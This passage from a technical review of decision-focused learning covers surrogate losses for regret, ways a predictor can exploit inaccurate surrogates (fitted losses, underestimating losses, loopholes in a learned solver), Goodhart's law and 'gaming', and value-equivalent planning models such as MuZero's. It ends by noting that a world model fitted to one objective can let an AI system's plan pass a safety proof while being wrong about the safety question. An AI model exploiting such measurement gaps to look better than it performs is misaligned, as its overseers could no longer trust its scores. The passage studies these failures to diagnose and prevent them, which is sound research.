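apart from logarithmic factors and a search error. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

The other algorithm updates the parameters using only the latest round, so old data don't hold it back. Its average dynamic regret shrinks like

((1 + P)/T)^(1/4)

where P is the total distance that the near-best parameters move over the T rounds. If they settle down, P grows slowly and the bound approaches the search error. If they move by a fixed amount every round, P grows as fast as T and the bound never improves.

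The proofs also assume that near-ties between decisions are rare and that a search procedure always gets close to the best parameters for the smoothed problem. The second assumption is hard to meet because training on decisions often stalls. The user must also see the costs of all the options after each round, which rules out cases like refugee placement. The feasible set must stay the same throughout, so the theorems cover changes in costs but not constraint shift.

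In the main experiment, the task was to choose the cheapest of several items in each of 5,000 rounds, using a linear predictor for costs that were far from linear. Both algorithms had lower average costs than online versions of accuracy training and SPO+, although their predictions were less accurate. But this is a weak test of adapting to change, because the true costs fluctuated without drifting. The parameters behind them were redrawn each round around a fixed center.

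## Can the predictor exploit the substitutes for regret used in training?

Most of the methods described so far train on a substitute for regret, because regret itself gives no useful gradient. The substitute may be a formula such as SPO+, a function fitted to measured values of regret, or the output of a neural network that stands in for the optimizer. Training can lower the substitute while regret stays the same or rises.

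In the first section's one-variable example, every negative prediction has a regret of 4. The SPO+ loss is 2,004 at a prediction of −1000 and 1,004 at −500, so training can nearly halve the loss without changing the decision. This is harmless with a single case, because the loss keeps falling until the decision is right. Problems arise when one predictor can't get every case right, or when the substitute loss is low at a prediction that leads to a bad decision.

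### Fitting a loss to measured regret

SPO+ requires costs that enter the problem linearly, and for many other problems an expert has to design a surrogate by hand. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, proposed learning the loss from examples instead:

1. For each training record, add random noise to the true values to make many candidate predictions.
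2. Run the optimizer on each candidate and measure its regret.
3. Fit a simple function to these measurements, with its lowest point at the true values.
4. Train the predictor to minimize the fitted functions, with no further calls to the optimizer.

The simplest choice of function is a weighted squared error,

w₁(ĉ₁ − c₁)² + w₂(ĉ₂ − c₂)² + …

where a large weight marks a quantity whose errors are expensive. Other versions use different weights for overestimates and underestimates, or add terms for errors that occur together. All of them are convex in the prediction, as SPO+ is.

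The fitted loss needs to be accurate for the predictions that the trained model will make, but it has to be fitted before that model is trained. Shah and colleagues assume that the predictions will end up close to the true values and sample only near those values.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 minute and two routes really take 10 and 11 minutes. About 24 percent of the candidates put the routes in the wrong order, and the fitted weights are about 0.087. If the routes take 10 and 20 minutes, almost no candidate gets the order wrong. Every measured regret is then zero, and the weights fall to the minimum the user has set, say 0.001. A prediction of (25, 15) for these routes has a fitted loss of only 0.25, although it delays the van by 10 minutes. For the routes that take 10 and 11 minutes, a prediction of (12, 10) delays the van by only 1 minute but has a higher fitted loss,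 0.44, so a predictor that had to make one of these mistakes would score better by choosing the longer delay.

Shah and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch for five kinds of fitted loss on the task of choosing websites for advertisements. Near the true values, all five matched the real loss about equally well, with average errors between 0.0092 and 0.0106. On the trained models' predictions, the average errors ranged from 0.0086 to 0.0558, and losses with larger errors there led to worse decisions. The loss with the smallest error near the true values had the largest error on its model's predictions and led to the worst decisions.

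Even so, the best fitted losses did well. On a scale where random predictions score 0 and perfect ones score 1, training for accuracy scored 0.48 on the advertising task, compared with 0.85 for a hand-designed surrogate and 0.93 for the best fitted loss. On a portfolio task, however, a neural network used as the loss scored −0.11, worse than random predictions, while training for accuracy scored 0.32. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the network's lack of convexity, since nothing forces its minimum to be at the true values.

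### A line that can't come close to the truth

In a follow-up, Shah, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Leaving the Nest*, tested a task in which the predictions can't be close to the true values. The user picks one of 50 items. Each item has a feature x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, and in the harder version of the task its value is

10x³ − 7.5x

This curve reaches 2.5 twice, at a rounded peak at x = −0.5 and at the end of a steep climb at x = 1. The best item is usually near the rounded peak, where many items are worth almost 2.5. But the predictor is a straight line, so the user can only pick an item at one end of the range. If the line slopes upward, the user picks the item with the largest x, typically worth about 1.7. If it slopes downward, the user picks the item with the smallest x, typically worth about −1.7.

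The scores in the table use the same scale as before. In the standard version, the value is 10x³ − 6.5x, so the item with the largest x is the best choice more often. Shah and colleagues propose the "global" loss as a remedy.

| Training method | Standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| SPO+ | 0.96 | −0.68 |
| Hand-designed smoothing | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Local fitted loss, 32 samples | −0.38 | −0.68 |
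| Local fitted loss, 2,048 samples | 0.96 | −0.67 |
| Global fitted loss, 32 samples | 0.96 | 0.69 |

In the harder version, an upward line scores about 0.69 and a downward line about −0.68, so the failing methods had almost always learned to pick from the wrong end. Accuracy training fails because the least-squares line has a slope of −1.5. The local losses fail because their samples add noise to the true values, which leaves the highest candidate near x = −0.5 most of the time, so the fitted loss weights errors on those items most heavily. This weighting helps a predictor that can follow the curve, but a straight line fits those items best by sloping downward.

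The remedy is to sample predictions that the model could plausibly make. Shah and colleagues train several straight-line models for accuracy, using high learning rates so that the models differ, and collect their predictions at intervals during training. Among these predictions, those from upward-sloping lines have lower regret.

Changing the source of the samples helped more than taking more of them. On the standard version with 32 samples, four kinds of loss scored between −0.95 and −0.38, and model-based sampling raised their scores to between 0.77 and 0.96. With 2,048 samples around the true values, three of the four still scored below −0.9.

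The follow-up also corrects an error that arises even when the predictor can output any value. Suppose a resource is worth 0.55 to person B, and either 0 or 1 to person A with equal probability. B should get it, because its average value to A is 0.5. Fitting a separate loss to each record gives A's squared error a weight of 0.385 when the true value is 0 and 0.582 when it is 1. The prediction for A that minimizes the average loss is a weighted mean,

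(0.385 × 0 + 0.582 × 1) / (0.385 + 0.582) = 0.602

so A gets the resource, and more records wouldn't change this. Shah and colleagues solve the problem by making the weights depend only on the features, which are known before the outcome. The weights then cancel, and the best prediction is the true average, as it is with ordinary squared error.

### One loss for every case

*Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted squared errors with a single neural network that estimates the regret from a prediction and the true values. The estimate is convex in the prediction by design, which avoids the false minima of an ordinary network. The training data also include the true values as predictions, with a regret of zero.

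The table shows regret with 32 samples per record, where 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. LANCER is an earlier method that alternates between updating the loss and updating the predictor.

| Training method | Inventory | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.242 | 0.189 |
| Local fitted loss | 0.378 | 0.193 |
| Global loss, weighted squared error | 0.371 | 0.187 |
| Global loss, directed quadratic | 0.369 | 0.256 |
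| LANCER | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Convex network | 0.174 | 0.185 |

On the inventory task, the local loss and both versions of Shah and colleagues' global loss produced over 50% more regret than accuracy training. The global losses used model-based samples, so plausible samples aren't enough if the loss function is too simple to describe the regret. Jeon and colleagues attribute the good results of LANCER and the convex network to their greater flexibility. But on the portfolio task, LANCER produced 30% more regret than accuracy training despite its flexibility.

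The convex network also depends on its samples, and its regret fell as their number increased. With 16 samples on one version of the advertising task, its regret was 0.272, higher than the 0.242 from accuracy training. Jeon and colleagues conclude that good decisions still require choosing the samples carefully.

A natural response is to update the fitted loss during training, since new samples can come from wherever the predictor has moved. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) replaces most solver calls with such a loss and describes it as an asymptotically unbiased estimator of regret, which means that systematic errors should disappear in the limit. Errors are still possible early in training, when the predictor may move furthest.

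### Surrogates that misjudge a misspecified model

Surrogates derived from a formula can also be poor measures of regret. In *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, Vishal Gupta and Michael Huang argue that the case for many of them rests on the unstated assumption that a good predictor nearly matches the observed costs. A misspecified model generally can't do this, and a loss such as SPO+ keeps growing with the size of the error even after the decision can't get any worse. Training may then sacrifice good decisions in many cases to reduce large errors in a few, even where this doesn't improve the decision.

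Their alternative starts from the predicted cost of the chosen decision:

V(ĉ) = min over w in S of ĉ·w

If the predicted costs change by a small multiple λ of the true costs, V changes by λ times the true cost of the chosen decision. The true cost is therefore a slope of V, and two calls to the optimizer are enough to estimate it:

loss = [V(ĉ) − V(ĉ − hc)] / h

where h is a small number. Suppose the true times are (10, 12) and the prediction is (12, 10). The van takes the second route, and V is 10. With h = 0.1, subtracting a tenth of the true times gives (11, 8.8), for which V is 8.8. The loss is (10 − 8.8)/0.1 = 12, exactly the time that the van will spend.

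The estimate is inexact only near a tie. For a prediction of (10, 10.1), the van takes the first route and spends 10 minutes, but the loss is 11. Moving the predictions further apart lowers the loss to 10, which gives training a slope to follow. Reducing h makes the loss more accurate but narrows the region where it slopes, so the plateaus described earlier return.

Gupta and Huang prove that if h shrinks suitably as the number of records grows, minimizing this loss leads to the best decisions the model family can produce, even when the model is misspecified. They describe this as the first such result for a differentiable surrogate. The result requires predictions that vary smoothly across cases and don't pile up at a single value. It also requires finding the minimum, which is hard because the loss isn't convex. In their experiments, they start from the SPO+ solution and choose h using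 separate validation data.

One experiment uses a yes-or-no decision whose average cost falls steeply from 2, crosses zero at x = 0.5 and then levels off at −0.2. Acting is worthwhile when x exceeds 0.5, a rule that a straight line can represent. But a straight line can't fit the costs themselves, and the least-squares line reaches zero at about x = 1.14, so accuracy training misses many cases where acting would help. SPO+ was almost as sensitive to this misspecification as accuracy training, and its results got worse as the noise became less symmetric. Misspecification hurt it significantly even when the noise was symmetric. Regret rose much more slowly with the directional losses.

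The size of the problem depends on the task. In the badly misspecified path benchmarks described earlier, SPO+ had far less regret than training for accuracy. Gupta and Huang found that the new losses did about as well as SPO+ on a similar benchmark, and did clearly better on a harder version with one safe path, one risky path and no other good options.

The direction of the approximation error matters too. The formula above never underestimates the cost of a decision. Replacing it with

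[V(ĉ + hc) − V(ĉ)] / h

gives a loss that never overestimates it. In the one-variable example with h = 0.1, a prediction of −0.01 leads to the wrong decision and a regret of 4, but this loss is only 0.1. A predictor can therefore get a very good score by staying just on the wrong side of the boundary. In a test by Gupta and Huang, minimizing the underestimate led to a decision rule with significant regret, while the original formula led to a nearly optimal one.

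The differentiable black-box method, which did badly in several earlier comparisons, uses the same underestimate with a large h. Gupta and Huang suggest this may explain its poor results. As in the optimizer's curse, minimizing an inaccurate loss favors predictors whose true loss it underestimates.

### Loopholes in a learned solver

Calling the optimizer during training can take many hours for hard routing problems. In *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) train a neural network to replace the optimizer. The network takes the costs of all the roads and gives each road a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it selects that road. They then freeze the network and train the predictor through it. A separate program later turns the numbers into a real route.

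The predictor could exploit these partial selections. For example, a loss that counted only travel cost would favor an empty route, because selecting no roads brings that cost to zero. Zheng and colleagues add penalties to prevent this, along with others that discourage half-selected roads and loops disconnected from the route.

Loops cause a more subtle problem when a traveler starts at a fixed point and collects rewards from as many sites as a travel budget allows. A simple loss would still count the rewards from a loop that visits two sites but doesn't connect to the start. Zheng and colleagues reduce a site's reward if too little of the selected route leaves the start, or if too little enters a pair of sites from outside that pair. This removes all the reward from an isolated loop of two sites, but an isolated loop of three keeps its full reward as long as another road leaves the start,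 because each pair in the loop has a road entering it from the third site. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee a connected route.

They also warn that the predictor may produce costs for which the network is inaccurate. To limit this, training starts from the least-squares predictor. After each pass through the data, they turn the selections into real routes, score those routes with the true costs on separate cases, and keep the version of the predictor that scores best. A loophole in the loss can still misdirect training, but it doesn't affect how this check scores a route.

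The table shows regret and training time for tours of 200 locations in the most misspecified setting. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Training method | Solver used for the final tour | Regret | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact | 178.4% | 1 second |
| SPO+ with exact solver | Exact | 25.7% | 13 hours |
| SPO+ with learned solver | Exact | 35.2% | 8 minutes |
| Through the learned solver | Learned | 21.1% | 1.6 minutes |
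| Through the learned solver | Exact | 14.1% | 1.6 minutes |

The last two rows use the same predictor. Replacing the network with an exact solver lowered regret in all six settings that Zheng and colleagues tested. If the predictor had scored well mainly by exploiting the network's mistakes, its decisions should have become worse after the replacement.

The budget task gave the opposite result in 11 of 12 settings. In one of them, regret was 14.8% with the learned solver and 21.5% with an exact one. The predictor may have adapted to the quirks of the network it trained with. Another possible explanation is that an exact solver tends to use as much of the predicted budget as it can, so its plans may fail more often when the true costs are higher than predicted.

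Using the learned solver inside SPO+ increased regret in all six tour settings. SPO+ requires the maximum over every possible route. A solver that misses this maximum makes the loss too small, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be at least as large as regret.

### When a step on the surrogate helps

A substitute can be useful without equaling regret, as long as the steps training takes improve decisions. Shen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, analyzes one small training step at a time, comparing the gradient of the substitute with the gradient of the decision loss. Both the substitute and the decision loss are averaged over the population of cases, which can make the decision loss smooth.

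Shen proves that, when the surrogate's gradient is nonzero, every small step that lowers the surrogate also lowers the decision loss if and only if the gradients of the surrogate and the decision loss point in exactly the same direction. Suppose raising the first of two parameters by ε raises both the surrogate and the decision loss by ε, while raising the second by ε raises only the decision loss, also by ε. Lowering the first parameter by ε improves both. But if the same step also raises the second parameter by 2ε, the surrogate still falls by ε and the decision loss rises by ε.

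Gradient descent on the full surrogate would take the harmless step in this example. In practice, each step uses only a few records, and their gradient can point in a different direction. Shen's bound on the total harm adds up the mismatch between the gradients during training, plus a term for the curvature of the two losses.

Shen trained a policy to copy demonstrations in a simulated grid with two goals, and increased the share of bad demonstrations. The cosine of the angle between the gradients of the imitation score and the policy's performance fell from 0.96 to −0.69, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In all 20 runs, Shen could then find a step that improved the imitation score but made the policy worse.

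The surrogate and the decision measure matched less well in a small language model trained on worked solutions to math problems, even before any labels were corrupted. The surrogate was the likelihood of the solution and its answer, and the decision measure was the probability of choosing the correct option. With ordinary data, the cosine between their gradients was 0.074, so a step that improved one was almost unrelated to improvement in the other. Corrupting the labels used to compute the surrogate lowered the cosine to −0.605, and harmful steps existed in all five runs. Shen constructed these steps deliberately, so they show that a surrogate can misdirect training but not how often it does.

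Shen also proves that allowing more parameters to change can increase the mismatch but never reduce it, because training can move in more directions. Yet in both experiments, the policy or model with the most trainable parameters ended with the lowest decision loss in every run. Restricting a predictor to make it harder to exploit a surrogate may therefore increase decision loss overall.

### Goodhart's law and the word "gaming"

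Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people pursue it as a target. Shah and colleagues' five fitted losses are an example. All five measured decision quality about equally well near the true values, but training on them produced predictions away from those values, where some of the losses measured it badly.

It would be too broad to apply the law to every failure of decision-focused learning. Some failures come from a wrong substitute, others from measuring the right objective on too little data, and others from training on too narrow a task. Scoring the same predictor in different ways can help tell them apart:

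| Cause | Where the problem appears | Would more records of the same task help? | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong substitute | True regret is needlessly high on the training records | Usually not | Predicting zero for every route |
| Too little data | Regret is low on the training records but high on new cases | Yes | The coffee stand |
| Too narrow a task | Regret is low on new cases but high under new constraints | No | The road to the farm |

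"Needlessly" matters because a misspecified or noisy problem can have high regret under any predictor. The predictor's regret should therefore be compared with that of another predictor from the same model family, such as the upward line in the 50-item task. Comparing the two predictors' training losses, as described earlier, shows whether a stalled search caused the high regret instead.

"Gaming" fits best when a predictor scores well because the substitute inaccurately measures how good its decisions are. Examples include predicting zero when ties are broken in the predictor's favor and keeping predictions just on the wrong side of a boundary where the loss underestimates regret. Collecting rewards from an isolated loop would also count.

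SPO+ on a misspecified model fails for a different reason. It never underestimates regret, so it can't make a bad decision look better than it is. The predictor minimizes a loss that ranks the available options badly. The local losses in the 50-item task are closer to being exploited, because they measured regret only on predictions that no line could make and then favored the wrong line.

A predictor that does well only on its training records, as at the coffee stand, is showing ordinary overfitting, not gaming, even though its score also makes it look better than it is. Poor performance under new constraints isn't gaming either, because the predictor did well on the only task it was trained to do.

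## Do learned models used for planning fail in the same way?

So far, the optimizer has made one decision from each prediction. Many systems make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers model this setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches for policies that collect a lot of reward.

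In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a transition model from experience and then uses it to search for the policy that would do best if the model were right. The transition model corresponds to the van's predicted travel times, and the planner corresponds to the optimizer. SAHELI, the system that Verma and colleagues describe, used a small learned transition model to choose which mothers to call.

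### Right values from a wrong model

The value of a policy π in state s is the average total reward that it collects from there on:

v_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Looking one step ahead from s gives the Bellman operator, which turns any function v of the state into

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ·v(s′) ]

where a is the action that π takes and s′ is the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if

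T̃_π v = T_π v

for every π and v in those sets, where the tilde marks the model's version. In words, looking one step ahead in the model gives the same answer as looking one step ahead in the real environment. Proper value equivalence requires only that the model give the right value, v_π, for every policy in the set. Neither version requires the model to predict the right next state.

Suppose a taxi works in two zones, downtown and the airport. A local fare earns 10 and leaves the taxi in the same zone. From downtown, the taxi can also drive to the airport empty and earn nothing. At the airport, it can wait for a long fare, which earns 30 and ends downtown. Each action takes an hour, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A learned model is correct except that it predicts a local fare downtown ends at the airport. The table shows the value of each policy for a taxi that starts downtown.

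| Action downtown | Action at the airport | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fare | Local fare | 100 | 100 |
| Drive empty | Local fare | 90 | 90 |
| Drive empty | Long fare | 142 | 142 |
| Local fare | Long fare | 100 | 195 |

The model gives the right values for three of the four policies, including the best one. Its mistake doesn't affect the first policy, because a taxi that only takes local fares earns the same in both zones. But a planner that uses the model will choose the fourth policy, which the model values at 195 but which actually earns 100.

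Grimm and colleagues prove that planning is safe if the model gives the right value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). Such a model can still ignore irrelevant details, like the background of an image. They also note that omitting a single policy can break the guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it. In the taxi example, the omitted policy is a poor one that looks good in the model. Training can rarely cover every policy, since a problem with only 24 states and four actions has about 280 trillion deterministic policies.

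Value equivalence is still a stricter goal than low regret. A decision-focused model has low regret if it leads the planner to a good policy, even when it assigns the wrong value to every policy.

### What MuZero's model could evaluate

MuZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi with a learned model. Training compares the model's predictions of future rewards, values and actions with what happened in real play and with the results of MuZero's own search. The loss doesn't require the model to predict the next board or screen. To choose an action, MuZero tries many sequences of actions in the model. A separate network, the policy prior, guides which actions it tries.

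In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence earned.

On MuZero's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with their length, so the model wasn't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data. He and colleagues then tested every sequence of eight actions on the pole task and every sequence of four actions on the others. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was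 most accurate for the policy from its own stage. On the pole and landing tasks, early models had large errors on later policies, which limits planning because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

To see how much the prior mattered, He and colleagues replaced it with one that gave every action equal probability. The search then worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. With the learned prior, planning did better than the prior alone on the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than with a perfect model, and it did no better on Breakout. On the pole task, the sequences that the search tried had smaller value errors when the learned prior guided it. The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

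In the test without the prior, He et al. also removed the network that normally estimates the value of positions at the end of a search, and continued with random play in the model for up to 16, 128 and 32 steps on the three tasks. Training had run the model for only 10, 10 and 5 steps, so some of the failure may come from looking much further ahead than training did.

The study also had no comparison model trained for accuracy. Any learned model is likely to do worse on unfamiliar actions, so the results can't show how much of the problem comes from training on values. He and colleagues suspect that losses with more detailed targets would generalize better when data are limited. An earlier experiment partly supports this. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, added losses that trained MuZero to predict future images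 or its own future internal states. This helped on unseen video game levels, but less so when a robot arm faced new reward functions.

Newer planners still use value equivalence. *VPFlow* (2026) treats two predicted states as interchangeable if they have the same value for reaching the goal. It also keeps the policy close to the recorded data, a restriction much like the one MuZero's prior imposes.

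### A loss that favors certainty

Training on values can go wrong even with unlimited data. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's loss and several related losses are uncalibrated for models that output probabilities, which means that a wrong model can have a lower loss than the correct one.

The loss is the squared difference between the value of a next state drawn from the model and the value of the real next state. If the real next state is worth 10 with 70 percent probability and 0 otherwise, its average value is 7, and each mismatch between the draw and the real state has a squared error of 100. The correct model's draw differs from the real state 42 percent of the time, so its average loss is 42. A model that always predicts the better state is wrong only 30 percent of the time, so its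 average loss is 30. Training therefore favors the second model, even though it estimates the average value as 10 instead of 7.

In general, the average loss is

(model's average value − true average value)² + variance in the model + variance in reality

The last term doesn't depend on the model, but the middle one penalizes the model for being uncertain, even when the outcome really is uncertain. Voelcker and colleagues draw several next states from the model, use them to estimate this variance, and subtract it from the loss. In the example, the correct model's loss falls to 21 and the other model's stays at 30. MuZero also uses the loss to train its value estimates. The correction isn't enough for that, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value estimates separately.

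In tests on small random MDPs, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. On harder simulated control tasks, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved results for a humanoid but made less difference for a dog.

MuZero's original model avoids the variance problem because it predicts a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a flexible enough model of this kind can give the right one-step value even in a random environment. In the example, it would get the right value by predicting a state worth 7, even though the real next state is always worth 0 or 10. In practice, however, probabilistic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues note that such models can make it harder for the learned values to exploit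 errors in the transition model.

### New policies under the same reward

Decision-focused training doesn't always make a model worse on unfamiliar policies. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) uses it for digital twins, which are simulations of real systems, such as patients, that let users compare plans before choosing one. It trains the twins partly on whether they rank policies correctly. The true ranking is usually unknown, so *DT²* estimates it from past records with off-policy evaluation.

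In one of their examples, the model has to describe an action's effect with a straight line, though the true effect follows a cubic curve. As in the 50-item task, the least-squares line slopes the wrong way, so the model trained for accuracy ranks three policies in reverse order. The decision-focused model ranks them correctly.

Across six simulated control tasks and five kinds of neural network, adding the ranking loss cut average regret from 4.08 to 1.88 and raised squared error by 17 percent. Amad and van der Schaar also tested the twins in a simulator of cancer treatment, on 11 policies that weren't in the training data. Regret was 49 with the ranking loss and 96 without it, though each figure has a standard error of about 18.

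These results are more encouraging than those of the MuZero study, but the training differed. In the control tasks, the ordinary simulation loss had 90 percent of the weight, so the model still had to predict the next state fairly well. The reward also stayed the same.

### Scoring visits that can't happen

Planning in an MDP can also be written as a linear program. Its unknowns are the occupancies y(s, a), which measure how often the agent will be in state s and take action a, with later visits counting for less. The program maximizes total reward, r·y, subject to flow constraints that make the visits to each state match the arrivals. The predicted transition probabilities appear in these constraints, so a wrong prediction can let an impossible plan satisfy them.

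Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, show that this creates a loophole. A convenient training loss multiplies the planner's predicted visits by the true rewards. In the taxi example, the planner with the wrong model predicts that the taxi will alternate between the two zones and earn 10 and 30 in turn, for a score of 195, even though the taxi could never make those visits. The correct model scores only 142, so training would favor the wrong one.

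Zhao and colleagues close the loophole by minimizing

−r·y + ν·(Hy − b) + ρ‖Hy − b‖²

where H contains the true flow constraints and b records where the agent starts. Hy − b is zero only if the predicted visits are possible in the real environment. The list ν gives the value of being in each state under the best policy, and ρ is a positive number that the user chooses. In the taxi example, the middle term charges the wrong model for about 4.7 airport visits by a taxi that would really have been downtown. Being at the airport is worth 15.8 more than being downtown, so the charge is about 75. This cuts the score from 195 to 120, below the correct model's 142, and the last term lowers it further. Zhao and colleagues prove that the correct model always minimizes the new loss. Computing the loss requires the true rewards and transition probabilities for every training case.

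They tested several decision-focused methods on managing inventory, walking along a cliff on slippery ground and balancing a pole. The best method had lower average regret than training for accuracy on all three tasks. The improvement was modest for inventory but large for the pole, where regret fell from about 45 to 3. The method with the lowest regret on the pole task also smoothed the loss by averaging the solutions to randomly simplified versions of the program. The proof doesn't automatically cover this smoothing.

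### When the goal changes

People learn transition models partly so that they can reuse them when the goal changes. A tumor responds to a drug the same way whether the doctor wants to shrink it as fast as possible or to limit side effects. But a decision-focused model can depend on the goal used in training, much as the van's predicted times depended on the allowed routes.

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, consider rewards that mix several known components. With two components, the reward is

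R_w = w·R₁ + (1 − w)·R₂

Several models can lead to equally good policies at the training weight, w̄, and to very different ones at other weights. Sharma and colleagues use this freedom to choose a model that also works for other weights:

maximize over θ: the average of J_w(θ) over the expected range of w, subject to J_w̄(θ) ≥ δ

Here J_w(θ) is the reward that the policy planned with model θ actually collects when the weight is w, and δ is the lowest acceptable result on the original goal. Each training step plans a policy for every weight on a grid, measures the reward each policy collects, and adjusts θ.

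In their synthetic test, an agent moves 1.5 units with each step in one direction and 5 with each step in the other, but the model must use the same step size for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so the decision-focused model learns a step of about 1.5. The new rewards also give some weight to the second direction, where going past 13 brings a large penalty. From position 10, the decision-focused model predicts that the next step in that direction will end safely at 11.5, but it ends at 15. Accuracy training learns the average step, 3.25, so it predicts 13.25, which is past the limit, and the planner can account for the penalty. Accuracy training transferred better than ordinary decision-focused training, and the robust method did better than both while losing almost nothing on the training reward.

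In the cancer simulator, the task is to choose when to give a chemotherapy drug. The reward has one part that favors shrinking the tumor and another that penalizes high drug concentrations. The training weight on shrinking the tumor was 0.75, and the new weights ranged from 0.5 to 1. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's policies shrank the tumor by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more doses, both shrank it by about 50 percent.

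The models were linear, so their coefficients show what each one learned about the drug's concentration at the next step:

| | Accuracy | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of current concentration | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Effect of time since the start | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Typical prediction error | 0.14 | 3.94 | 1.70 |

The accuracy-trained model correctly finds that time has no effect of its own. The robust model overestimates the concentration late in treatment, which leads the planner to hold back doses when side effects matter. The ordinary model underestimates it, which leads the planner to treat more aggressively.

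These biases weaken one of Sharma and colleagues' arguments for simple models, which is that clinicians can inspect them and notice relationships that make no sense. The robust method learns such relationships by design when they improve the policy, so a clinician who corrected the effect of time might make the treatment worse.

The last test used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The model had 24 states and four actions, which combined fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. The training reward covered blood pressure and kidney function, and the new rewards also covered oxygen and consciousness. The ordinary decision-focused model did much worse as the reward moved away from the training reward. The accuracy-trained model was less sensitive to the change but did poorly overall, and the robust model did best. These results are estimates from reweighted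 records, because no patient received treatment under these policies.

Sharma and colleagues also bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy, but the bound for ordinary decision-focused training under a new reward is very loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a shortfall of 90, although no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 10. The robust method's bound is tighter only if training has made the model's errors small for that reward.

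The robust method requires knowing in advance the reward components and the range of weights that users might give them, but not the probability of each weight. It doesn't protect against a goal that isn't a mix of the listed components, for example if doctors later wanted to avoid a side effect that the drug's concentration doesn't reflect.

### How many goals reveal the environment

Training on more goals can rule out more wrong models. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies how many goals are enough. In a maze with one goal, a square's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so a model can be wrong about which of two equally distant squares an action leads to and still predict the right value. If a second goal is closer to one of those squares, their values for that goal differ, and the same mistake gives a wrong value.

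For a finite set of states, this becomes a system of linear equations for each state and action:

M·P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) lists the value of taking action a in state s, with one entry per goal. P(s, a) lists the unknown probabilities of the next states. M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state, and each entry is that goal's reward for reaching the state plus the discounted value from there on. If M's columns are linearly independent, which requires at least as many goals as next states, only one set of probabilities fits the values in Q(s, a). In a deterministic environment, the columns only need to differ from one another, and one goal is usually enough for that. For a taxi that only takes local fares, the columns for downtown and the airport are identical, so its values don't determine where a fare ends.

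In practice, a few goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to target positions, and with only four goals, they could extract an accurate model of the arm from the agents' values. Policies planned in that model were nearly optimal for reaching target speeds, which training had never rewarded. Sharma and colleagues found much worse results for ordinary decision-focused models, probably because ordinary decision-focused training requires only a good policy for one goal, while these agents had learned accurate values for their actions under several.

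Another approach is to explore without any reward. *World Action Planner* (2026) uses an earlier theorem to show that a single model learned this way can support good plans for every reward function. The plans' shortfall shrinks like 1/√K after K rounds of exploration. But the guarantee becomes useful only when K reaches about H³S²A, where H is the number of steps in a round, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Without constants, this comes to about 2.3 million ten-step rounds for an environment the size of the blood pressure model.

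These results matter for proposals to verify an AI system's plans against a world model, such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Grimm and colleagues show that a value-equivalent model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the values it learned. A taxi model that predicts earnings perfectly may be wrong about which streets the taxi uses, so the taxi could drive down a closed street even after a proof based on the model concluded that it wouldn't. If developers fitted a world model to one objective, its success on that objective is weak evidence about a safety question that the objective didn't cover. They would need to test the model's predictions about whatever the safety question depends on.

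## How can a model be kept accurate while it is trained on decisions?

The simplest remedy is to put prediction error back into the training loss:

loss = regret + α × squared error

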